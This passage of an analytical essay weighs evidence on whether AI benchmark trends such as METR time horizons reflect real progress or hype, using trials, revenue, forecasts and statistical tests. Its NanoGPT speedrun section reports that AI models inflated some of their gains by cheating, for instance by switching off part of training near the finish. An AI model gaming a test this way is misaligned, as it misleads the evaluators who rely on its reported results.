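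These adjustments have much smaller effects on earlier models, so they change the slope. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a year before Opus 4.6, had a horizon of one hour. The horizon doubled every 97 days between them if Opus 4.6 is at 12 hours, or every 143 days if it is at 5 hours and 20 minutes. Over the seven years since GPT-2, the same change lengthens the doubling time only from 5.8 to 6.3 months.

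METR's results for early 2026 look less dramatic at 80% success than at 50%. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon had attracted great attention, was roughly on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2 at 80%. Its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon, while Kwa and colleagues had found that the 80% horizon was usually a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizon. This suggests that the 50% figure was too high, the 80% figure too low, or both. When METR tested other reasonable curves, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 35% and their 80% horizons rose by up to 100%.

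Over longer periods the 50% and 80% horizons have risen at similar rates, so using the 80% horizon mostly lowers the trend line rather than changing its slope. Marcus prefers a higher standard because a system that fails half the time is too unreliable for many uses. But Kwa cautions that the 80% horizon isn't an independent check. METR calculates both horizons from the same curve, so a model that gets better at hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them.

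### How the chart reached investors

METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February 2026. Five days later, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that the latest results had turned the mood "from feverish to panicked". It also stated that AI was getting "twice as good" about every seven months, though METR measures the length of tasks AI can complete. On 3 March, METR corrected Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 14.5 hours to 12.

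In an April article carried by The Indian Express, Kevin Roose compares METR's chart to the presentations of Mary Meeker, an analyst whose graphs of internet growth moved markets in the early 2000s. He thinks it may be only a slight exaggeration to say that the chart is holding up the global stock market. This is an impression rather than a measurement, and the weak response of share indices to new models gives some reason to doubt it. But he also reports that chief executives have radically changed their strategies because AI might eventually replace whole departments, though the chart doesn't measure whether AI can do that. Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx, who works at METR, as saying that people read too much into the chart.

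Competition between OpenAI and Anthropic for the top score encourages comparisons that the data can't support. METR's error bars have usually covered a factor of two in each direction, so the standard error is about half a doubling. If two models' errors were independent, one model's time horizon would have to be about 2.7 times the other's for us to be reasonably confident that they differed. Models tend to pass and fail the same tasks, so the true threshold is somewhat lower, but the top model may still rank first by chance.

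### What evaluators need from developers

Evaluators can't test a model before its release unless the developer gives them access, and large tests of released models are expensive. METR's *Featured Research* page lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have given it access and free tokens. The free credits can be substantial. In 2026, an intruder used credentials stolen from METR to run public models for three weeks, using about $600,000 in credits that the models' developer had given METR for free. METR (2026) says it failed to notice partly because its own evaluations use so many tokens.

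METR states on its funding and policies page that accurate and impartial assessments are its highest priority, and promises to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove. Its stated policy is to publish a horizon for any public model once it has an estimate it is confident in, whether or not the result is favourable to the developer. A developer therefore has most influence over what METR can say about unreleased models, as Anthropic's redactions to the November study showed. For released models, the risk is that METR might hesitate to antagonise a company whose free tokens it would struggle to replace, and outsiders have no good way to detect that kind of caution.

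Epoch AI also has contracts with investment firms and consultancies, whose clients may gain or lose money depending on how fast AI progresses. These arrangements don't show that either organisation's results are biased, but a growing dependence on developers could affect the slope of a trend as well as its level.

### When one result looks like a stall

Selective reading can also make progress seem to stop. In METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools, programmers thought the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they were 19% slower. Roose reports that sceptics seized on the trial as proof that the revolution in AI coding was mostly hype. But a single trial measures only one point in time, so it couldn't show whether the tools were improving. In early 2026 METR estimated that the tools now sped programmers up by about 20%.

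The headlines about AI hitting a wall after GPT-5 reflected a similar mistake, this time about a single release. Random error alone would regularly make new models look disappointing. Suppose the true horizon doubles every four months and a company releases a model every two months, so each model is half a doubling ahead of the last. If each measurement has a standard error of half a doubling and the errors are independent, about 24% of new models will score below their predecessors. Another 24% will appear to have improved by at least twice as much as they really did. Errors shared between models would make both results less common, but even a steady trend could lead to headlines about a stall and an explosion in the same year.

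## Do the measured gains appear in real work and revenue?

Outcomes that evaluators neither choose nor score provide a check on test results. If AI systems have improved as much as the tests indicate, programmers should finish their own work sooner, researchers at AI companies should be able to give AI longer tasks, and customers should pay more. The evidence on these outcomes is patchier than the benchmark data, and people's impressions of their own productivity are especially unreliable.

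### METR's trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers. They worked on large public software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. The trial covered 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

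Listing the tasks before the coin flip avoided a weakness of earlier field studies, which had counted lines of code, tasks completed or pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). AI can raise all of these counts without helping developers get more done, for example by writing longer code or splitting one change into three.

METR measured the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

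and found that S was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. AI had slowed the programmers down. Beforehand they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, and felt like 80. Outside experts made the same mistake. Economists predicted a 39% saving and machine-learning specialists 38%.

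This may seem to contradict METR's own chart, which gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50% time horizon of about an hour. But a model with that horizon and a typical slope passes only about 35% of two-hour tasks. Suppose a programmer tries the AI first on every two-hour task and does the work by hand when it fails. If prompting the model and checking its work takes r minutes, the expected time is

r + 0.65 × 120 = r + 78 minutes

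AI then saves time only if r is below 42 minutes. If r is an hour, the task takes 138 minutes, 15% longer than without AI. The real success rate was probably below 35%, because METR bases its task lengths on newcomers' times, and these programmers knew their projects well. So the score can be accurate even if AI slowed these programmers down.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the rest. They also warned against assuming that AI would slow down other programmers. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) had found in *How much does AI impact development speed?* that 96 Google engineers spent about 21% less time on one assigned task with AI, though with a wide margin of error.

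### The follow-up that programmers didn't want to join

In August 2025 METR began a second trial, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results in February but called them an unreliable signal.

| Programmers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned for the second | −18% | −38% to +9% |
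| 47 newly recruited | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The often-quoted speedup of about 20% comes from the ten returning programmers. Weighting the two later groups by size gives a time saving of only about 6%, and both confidence intervals include zero effect. In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) noted posts that presented the trial as proof of an 18% boost, although METR had told readers not to rely on the data.

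METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because programmers withheld the tasks that AI helped with most. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. Others declined to take part, and recruitment was also harder because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

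A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if programmers withhold a few tasks from it. Suppose AI saves 60% of the time on six of a programmer's 20 equally long tasks and 5% on the other 14. The average saving is 21.5%, but if the programmer withholds those six, the measured saving is only 5%. Some programmers also ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they couldn't say how long any single task had taken.

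The evidence that the tools improved is stronger than the evidence that they saved a particular amount of time. AI multiplied task time by 0.82 for the returning programmers, compared with 1.19 for the whole group in the first trial. If both intervals are 95% intervals and the errors are independent, the difference is about 2.3 standard errors, which would be unlikely by chance. Six programmers dropped out and the tasks changed, which complicates the comparison, but the withheld tasks would tend to make the improvement look smaller. METR's summary, *Progress Report* (2026), makes a stronger claim than its detailed report, stating that the data suggest recent models cause "material acceleration".

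### What people say about their own productivity

The programmers in the first trial expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after working with it for weeks or months, they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experience barely changed their belief, which outside experts shared, so self-reports could reflect the general mood about AI even when people answer honestly. AI may also make work feel faster by making it less tiring, which is a real benefit but doesn't speed up research.

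In Anthropic's surveys, researchers reported a twofold productivity gain with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and a fourfold gain with Claude Mythos Preview, according to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Todd doubts the gains were that large and cites Ryan Greenblatt's outside estimate of about 1.6-fold. METR's trial gives a rough idea of the possible error. Its programmers thought they worked 1.25 times as fast with AI (1/0.80) but actually worked 0.84 times as fast (1/1.19), so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing Anthropic's fourfold figure by 1.5 leaves about 2.7, still well above Greenblatt's estimate. But no one knows whether the same error applies to different people using much better tools.

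OpenAI asked its staff what they would give up to keep their AI agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its members. These answers show great enthusiasm, but the choices were hypothetical. The programmers who turned down METR's paid work did give up pay, but someone who wrongly believed that AI saved a fifth of their time would have made the same choice.

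### Task data from inside OpenAI and Google

Records of completed work are better evidence than surveys. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) analysed sessions in which the company's researchers gave tasks to coding agents, AI systems that write and run code by themselves. An AI classifier judged whether each agent had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would probably take a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and OpenAI excluded sessions whose outcome was uncertain.

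OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) followed in November, with estimates of how often agents finished tasks on their own.

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Results varied greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs, 35% when they launched them and 25% when they wrote code for running finished models. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

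Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares such data with the benchmark trends. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model. His OpenAI figure already allows for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's time horizon are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than Google's. He also finds OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trends would predict.

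A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at one doubling every four months, real work would be about 20 months behind the benchmarks. Naam argues that the gap is also widening, which would mean the benchmark trend overstates how fast AI is improving at real work. Google published data for only one period, which isn't enough to show whether the gap is widening.

OpenAI's four percentages allow a rough check with METR's logistic curve. Let the two groups of tasks stand for lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their geometric midpoints. These are one doubling apart, so the slope β is simply the difference between their log-odds, where the log-odds of a success rate p are ln(p / (1 − p)). For March, β is −1.21 − (−1.90), or 0.69. For October it is −0.16 − (−0.62), or 0.46. The fitted curves give these horizons:

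| | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Agents got much better at long tasks but remained unreliable on short ones, so the rate of progress depends heavily on how much reliability the user needs. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's internal version of the ECI rose 16.4 points a year, which by that rule implies a doubling every 3.7 months. The internal task data are fairly close to that pace at 50% success but far from it at 80%.

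The 80% result, however, is sensitive to small changes in the data because it extrapolates the curve to tasks far shorter than two hours. If the October success rate on two- to four-hour tasks had been 48% instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would be 26 minutes and its doubling time about seven months. Naam used monthly data rather than two endpoints, but June to October is a short period. The evidence for low reliability is much stronger than the evidence for slow growth.

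### Why internal tasks look harder than benchmarks

Part of the gap comes from the two sources basing their task times on workers with different levels of skill. Naam acknowledges that an expert might finish some benchmark tasks up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmer METR has in mind. If OpenAI's time estimates are closer to an expert's, adjusting for this difference alone could reduce the gap from 33-fold to 3.3-fold, or from 20 months of progress to about seven. But ten is the upper end of the range, so the remaining gap is probably larger.

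The tasks also differ in how clearly they are specified. One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots* reports that Epoch AI had Claude Opus 4.7 build a software package that would take human engineers two to 17 weeks. The model finished in 14 hours, using $251 worth of tokens. The same model might still fail a half-hour request that depends on a conversation two researchers had last week. Someone has to write down what they said before an AI agent can use it, and that work doesn't count towards the length of the task.

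Researchers also delegate different tasks as the models improve. OpenAI observed in September that its staff were handing over longer and higher-level work. If the new tasks are harder than old ones of the same length, success rates will understate the models' progress. Success rates can also overstate progress if researchers learn which tasks the agents are good at and give them more of those. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate.

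Such a change could account for a large part of the rise. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on coding tasks. If monitoring grows from 30% to 60% of the work, the overall success rate rises from 41% to 57% with no improvement in the model. OpenAI could check for this by giving its old and new models the same sample of past requests. That comparison would have the advantages of a fixed benchmark and still use realistic tasks.

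### Counting code and counting discoveries

Anthropic has reported that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. The productivity gain is much smaller than eightfold because people write more code when it takes less effort, including code that wasn't worth writing before. Kwa's estimate depends on the merged code being useful, which the amount of code doesn't measure.

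Code can pass its tests and still not be good enough to use. METR asked software project maintainers to review fixes that recent AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, and they would have rejected about half of those that passed the benchmark's tests. A model that scores 80% might therefore produce acceptable work on only about 40% of the problems, although human feedback or better instructions could raise that share.

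OpenAI reports that researchers who ran experiments in August 2026 ran more of them, on average, than at any time since its records began in January 2025. But OpenAI's computing power also grew greatly over that period, and running more experiments doesn't guarantee more useful results. The company acknowledges that overall progress probably won't grow as fast as its activity figures.

Discoveries are closer to what people want from research. In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR used public records to check whether discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms were accelerating. Verbose code doesn't inflate these records, but they can still be misleading. For example, more security flaws might come to light because more people are looking for them, or an AI system might find many minor flaws without finding the serious ones any sooner.

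The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest in which volunteers train a small language model to a fixed goal as quickly as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024, they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains how METR used the contest to compare the cost of human and AI research. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve the record on their own.

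Humans had made 82 recorded improvements in a contest, putting in an estimated $250,000 worth of work. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, made no real progress on it, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. The newer models did better, as the benchmarks would predict, but they still contributed very little. The best model's "expenditure horizon", METR's term for the budget at which humans and AI achieve equal gains, was $3,300.

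The trial started from a record that people had already optimised heavily, so the easiest gains were gone. METR also tested the models working alone, whereas researchers normally work with AI. Models newer than Claude Opus 4.8 could do better. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, though most only adjusted settings. Some of the apparent gains came from cheating, such as switching off part of the training just before the finish.

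### What revenue can show

Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. Companies that pay more for AI are probably getting something more useful, and competition from free models tends to keep prices below the value customers receive. He finds that the leading developers' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

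Combined revenue can accelerate like this even if every company grows at a constant rate. Todd puts OpenAI's growth at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at tenfold. The table shows two imaginary companies that grow at roughly these rates.

| Year | Company A, growing 3.5-fold | Company B, growing 10-fold | Growth in combined revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | $1 million | |
| 1 | $35 million | $10 million | 4.1-fold |
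| 2 | $123 million | $100 million | 4.9-fold |
| 3 | $429 million | $1,000 million | 6.4-fold |

The faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year, so Todd doesn't treat the rise as clear evidence of faster progress. He would be more convinced if Anthropic kept growing tenfold a year once it could no longer take customers from OpenAI.

In spring 2026 the podcaster Rob Wiblin argued that Anthropic's revenue growth was a good indication of how much more useful Claude Opus 4.6 was. The company's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months. He expected Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding for safety reasons, to be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. He therefore thought that withholding it was very expensive and showed that the company took the danger seriously. Critics objected that he hadn't shown where the hundreds of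 billions came from. They also argued that AI companies heavily subsidise their services, and that Anthropic could be building excitement before going public.

The growth shows that customers wanted Claude, though some may have switched from rivals. We can't reliably calculate from it what an unreleased model would earn. Revenue also depends on price. If a developer halves its price and customers use three times as much, revenue rises by 50% with no change in the model. A subsidy can increase revenue this way while the developer loses money on every request. Customers still think the service is worth what they pay, but they might not buy it at a price that covered its cost.

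Customers can also be wrong about what they are buying, as METR's first trial shows. A programmer who earns $150 an hour, works 160 hours a month and believes that AI saves 20% of that time would value the saved time at $4,800 a month. They would pay for a subscription even if AI were slowing them down. A company that fears falling behind its competitors might buy AI for all its staff on even weaker evidence. Renewals are more informative than first purchases because customers have had time to find out whether the product helps, though the programmers in METR's trial had not found out by the time it ended.

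When suppliers invest in AI developers, the deals mostly distort the suppliers' revenue. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer that spends the money on its chips, the chip maker's sales rise by $10 billion but the developer's don't. The developer's revenue does depend on investors when its customers are start-ups that pay for AI with venture capital. Those sales could disappear in a funding slump even if no model got worse.

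Chip rental prices have some of the same problems. Todd notes that the cost of computing power, which had usually fallen about 30% a year, rose 30% in four months. Prices could rise because customers are finding more uses for AI or because investors are paying for larger training runs. A shortage of computing power can also limit revenue. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter of 2026, an annual growth rate of 81-fold, and Todd expected a lack of computing power to end that pace even if the models kept improving.

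### An invalid test or slow adoption?

When high scores have little effect on work or revenue, the test may be measuring the wrong thing, or people may not yet be using the capability it measures. Electric motors, the classic example of slow adoption, worked well by 1900, but the economist Paul David showed in 1990 that factories took decades to redesign their buildings and routines around them. Weak productivity growth in those years was therefore a poor measure of the motors' quality.

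Slow adoption can't explain much of the gap at OpenAI. Its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at the prices customers pay, and Infobae reports that two thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once at peak times. If agents there are still only 80% reliable on tasks of about 15 minutes, the gap must come from the tasks, the time estimates or the models. In METR's first trial, however, inexperience may have contributed to the slowdown. METR gave the programmers subscriptions and basic training, but only 44% had used Cursor before.

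Elsewhere in the economy, slow adoption is a more plausible explanation. An insurer may need a year to give an AI agent safe access to its records, and the agent earns its developer little in the meantime. Modest revenue from insurers would therefore be weak evidence against the capability trend. If an agent kept failing when it already had the records, clear instructions and experienced users, that would be much stronger evidence that the tests had overstated its abilities.

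## How can one test whether hype drives a trend?

Weak results in real work can show that test scores overstate what AI systems do, but not that hype is the reason. To test for hype, researchers need outcomes that would differ depending on which explanation is correct.

| Hypothesis | Scores on held-out tests | Scores after a lasting fall in funding | Independent re-runs of announced results |
|---|---|---|---|
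| Hype falsifies the measurements | Rise more slowly than scores on public tests | No clear prediction | Fall short by a growing margin |
| Hype pays for real progress | Rise as fast as scores on public tests | Rise more slowly, after a delay of one to three years | Match the announcements |
| Hype affects only how people read the scores | Rise as fast as scores on public tests | No change | Match the announcements |
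| Hype has no effect | Rise as fast as scores on public tests | No change | Match the announcements |

It is unclear how a fall in funding would affect falsification, because companies might tune their models to tests less when they have fewer investors to impress, or more when they are desperate for money. The last two rows are identical because misreading doesn't change any score. To tell them apart, researchers would have to check whether public claims about AI become more exaggerated when sentiment is high. Re-runs need the same harness as the original test, or a difference in memory settings could be mistaken for dishonesty.

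### Judging a trend on data it hasn't seen

A researcher who suspects that progress is speeding up can fit a straight line and a curve to past scores and see which fits more closely. The curve nearly always does, because its extra parameter lets it follow random errors. Suppose an index stands at 0, 1 and 3 in successive years. A quadratic curve passes through all three points and predicts 6 for the fourth year. The best straight line misses each point slightly and predicts 4.3. If the fourth result is 4.5, the line predicted it better.

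METR's 2025 paper compared curves using the same data it had fitted them to. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its results since 2019 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. METR also rejected a logistic curve, which eventually levels off, because it saw no sign of slowing. The early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data could put the estimated ceiling almost anywhere.

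In April 2026 Epoch AI used a stricter method, expanding-window cross-validation, on the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon, a mathematics index and an index based on the machine-learning test WeirdML V2. It fitted eight rival curves to the models released before a cut-off date, then measured how far each curve missed the results of the next six months. It added one more result, fitted the curves again, and continued until the data ran out. For the ECI, the first cut-off was June 2024. The slowest candidate was a straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola,

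y = a + b / (t₀ − t)

which reaches infinity on the date t₀.

Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had accelerated since 2023 on every measure except WeirdML V2. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. But when Epoch AI left out individual results or short stretches of the data, other accelerating curves sometimes predicted better, so it couldn't establish a precise growth rate.

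Excited investors might also lead companies to release models more often, which can look like faster progress even if the best score rises at the same speed. Epoch AI checked for this by repeating the analysis with an estimated best score for every day, so that months with many releases didn't count more than others. Its main conclusions stayed the same.

The study is strong evidence about the shape of the trend but not about its cause, because its curves depend only on the date and on whether a model is a reasoning model. If developers tuned their models to the tests more heavily each year, the inflated scores would accelerate, and an accelerating curve would predict them well. The curve would predict scores equally well if investors had funded faster real progress.

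The method also doesn't remove hindsight entirely. Epoch AI chose its candidate curves in 2026, when reasoning models were well known. In June 2024 nobody would have thought to draw a separate line for them.

### Forecasts recorded in advance

Hindsight can't affect a forecast that someone publishes before the results exist. In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon was doubling about every seven months. Extending that trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of one hour gives about 1 hour 40 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025, when METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the trend gives about 3 hours, and METR measured 12 hours. METR had changed its tasks before it measured Opus 4.6, but even its lowest adjusted estimate for that model, 5 hours 20 minutes, was well above the trend.

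Anyone who expected the trend to collapse that year was wrong. But we can't tell from the error whether hype was involved, because growing score inflation and growing investment could each push results above the earlier trend line.

A larger set of forecasts comes from an online survey that was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, explain that they created it at a time when many people were asking whether AI had hit a wall. The table shows the median forecasts for the end of 2025 and the results, from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

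| Measure | Value given to forecasters | After o3's announcement | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, where 1 is the human experts' score | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
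| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The 421 respondents were unusually optimistic about the pace of AI. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. If enthusiasm had biased their forecasts, those forecasts should have been too high, but among the measures in the table, only the SWE-bench Verified forecast clearly was. They also overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did. But they underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey gave them an old starting figure. Even tripling the true rate at the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, gives only $19.2 billion.

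OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which made some of the forecasts easier. A forecast of 40% on FrontierMath implied a gain of 38 points in early December but only 16 in January. Planned Obsolescence describes one forecaster who answered on 13 December, a week before the announcement, and was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

Benchmark scores can be inflated even when forecasts of them are accurate. Some respondents expected rapid gains on SWE-bench Verified because companies tune their models to it. If they had been right, their forecast would have been accurate, but the scores would still have been inflated. Epoch AI found it slightly puzzling that the result wasn't closer to 90%, and doubted that faulty questions were the reason. OpenAI's later audit suggests that faulty questions were at least part of the reason.

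Forecasters also have to choose a measure that will still work when the result arrives. Before METR had published a result for Claude Mythos Preview, Todd predicted a 50% horizon of around 40 hours and an 80% horizon of about six. METR added the model to its chart in May 2026 but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the 40-hour prediction could not be checked. Todd also noted that Mythos seemed to be on trend on Epoch AI's index, but represented six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's version. Forecasters who don't name the index in advance can claim success using whichever one fits their prediction.

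Better data for testing hype may come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists and people with strong forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a round of questions on both AI research and the valuations of technology companies. Researchers could check whether the panellists who expected the highest valuations also overestimated technical progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panellists surveyed in April and May 2026 expected AI to have a larger impact than they had nine months earlier. Either better models or general excitement could explain that change, and only the eventual results can show whether it was justified. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress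 in 2026*, the successor to the survey of 2025 forecasts, collects predictions about benchmarks, revenue and public opinion.

### Does sentiment move before scores?

If hype drives measured progress, sentiment should rise before scores do. Economists often study such timing with a test that Clive Granger proposed in 1969. One series "Granger-causes" another if its past values improve predictions of the other series beyond what that series' own past provides. In its simplest form, the test fits

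change in score = a + b × (previous change in score) + c × (previous change in sentiment) + error

and asks whether c differs from zero by more than chance would explain. The researcher then swaps the two series to see whether scores predict sentiment.

Despite its name, the test detects only which series moves first. Suppose investors hear from employees that a company's next model is excellent. The shares rise in March and the model sets a record in May. Share prices would then predict the score without having affected it.

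The equation uses changes because any two series that rise steadily are highly correlated. The table compares an imaginary AI index with the height of a growing child.

| Year | AI index | Child's height (cm) | Change in index | Change in height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 100 | | |
| 1 | 142 | 107 | 12 | 7 |
| 2 | 158 | 113 | 16 | 6 |
| 3 | 174 | 120 | 16 | 7 |
| 4 | 186 | 126 | 12 | 6 |

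The correlation between the index and the height is 0.998, while the correlation between their yearly changes is exactly zero. A chart of the ECI next to Nvidia's share price since 2023 would look just as convincing as the first comparison and would mean as little. (There is an exception when two series drift but always return to the same relationship, which economists call cointegration. The levels then carry real information, but it takes a long record to establish this.)

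In *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Granger tests to check whether returns on the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy US share index, predicted growth in three measures of technology, or the reverse. The measures were investment in information technology, productivity and patents. The tests covered 39 months of the dot-com boom and 33 to 35 months of the AI boom, and found no predictive relationship in either direction in either boom.

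In 36 months outside the AI boom, all three technology measures predicted returns, and returns predicted productivity. Chen and colleagues consider this normal, since technology affects profits and share prices affect investment. But it would be surprising if these links disappeared during a boom, when companies find it easiest to raise money. The samples may be too small to detect them, and Chen and colleagues call the results supportive rather than conclusive. Their measures also describe the whole US economy, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about AI benchmark scores.

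### How much data would a timing test need?

Small samples are an even bigger problem for capability scores. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top position on the ECI has changed hands 17 times since February 2024. Suppose a researcher compares the size of each of those 17 advances with the change in sentiment beforehand. The smallest correlation that reaches the conventional 5% level is

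r = t / √(n − 2 + t²)

where n is the number of observations and t is a threshold from standard statistical tables. For 17 observations t is 2.131, so r is 2.131 / √(15 + 4.54), or about 0.48. Squaring this gives 0.23, which means that sentiment would have to account for about 23% of the variation in the size of the advances.

A real effect could easily be smaller. The last column of the next table gives the chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3.

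| Number of changes of leader | Smallest correlation that reaches the 5% level | Chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.48 | 21% |
| 30 | 0.36 | 36% |
| 50 | 0.28 | 56% |
| 85 | 0.21 | 80% |

With 17 changes, a researcher would miss such an effect about four times out of five. The median leader has stayed on top for about seven weeks, and at that pace collecting 85 changes would take more than 11 years. A test on present data would therefore probably find "no significant link" between hype and progress, whether or not one exists.

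Errors in the scores further reduce the chance of detecting a correlation. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.29 and Claude Fable 5 a score of 161.00, with confidence intervals 11 to 12 points wide. Some of that uncertainty probably affects both models equally, but a difference of 0.29 points is still far too small to rank them. If half the variation in measured advances is random error, a true correlation of 0.5 appears on average as 0.5 × √0.5, or about 0.35, which is below the threshold.

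Nobody knows exactly how long investment takes to produce results, which makes the test even less reliable. A researcher who tests several delays at the 5% significance level and reports the best one will find a link by chance more than 5% of the time.

Weekly data on AI use offer much larger samples. Borri and colleagues compared 112 weeks of their index of AI use with growth in Google searches for "Artificial intelligence". Search growth accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in the index. They removed that part and found that the remainder still helped explain differences in share returns. Researchers could remove the effect of public attention from capability scores in the same way, but search counts are a crude measure of attention, so some hype would remain.

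### When a boom raises the thing it is compared with

Controlling for technology can also hide hype. Without that control, however, the GSADF test for explosive prices found a bubble 93% to 100% of the time in Chen and colleagues' simulations of a new technology spreading through an economy with no bubble. They propose estimating from earlier data how prices depend on technology, subtracting that part from the current price, and testing the rest.

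The remedy fails if the bubble itself pays for more technology. Let φ be the share of a bubble that ends up in the technology estimate. What remains after the subtraction is

remainder = (1 − φ) × bubble + noise

Suppose a bubble adds 40 points to an index. If the boom also finances enough investment and patents to raise the technology estimate by 20 points, φ is 0.5, and the test can detect only the remaining 20 points of the bubble. A positive result is therefore fairly trustworthy, but a negative one may mean only that the boom financed real technology. After accounting for technology, Chen and colleagues found explosive prices from December 1999 to March 2000 but none in the AI rally of 2020 to 2025. They do not conclude that there was no AI bubble.

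The same difficulty affects tests of capability trends. Even if sentiment has no effect on scores after a researcher controls for computing power, hype may have attracted the investment that paid for that computing power.

### Natural experiments

To get round this, economists look for natural experiments, in which some outside event changes one factor for some groups and not for others. They compare the change in the affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Suppose a rise in interest rates makes it hard for young AI companies to sell shares, while companies that pay for AI out of their own profits can carry on. If held-out scores at the first group slow from 14 points a year to 9, and those at the second from 13 to 11, the estimated effect of the funding shock is

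(9 − 14) − (11 − 13) = −3 points a year

The subtraction removes whatever slowed both groups, such as a shortage of new ideas.

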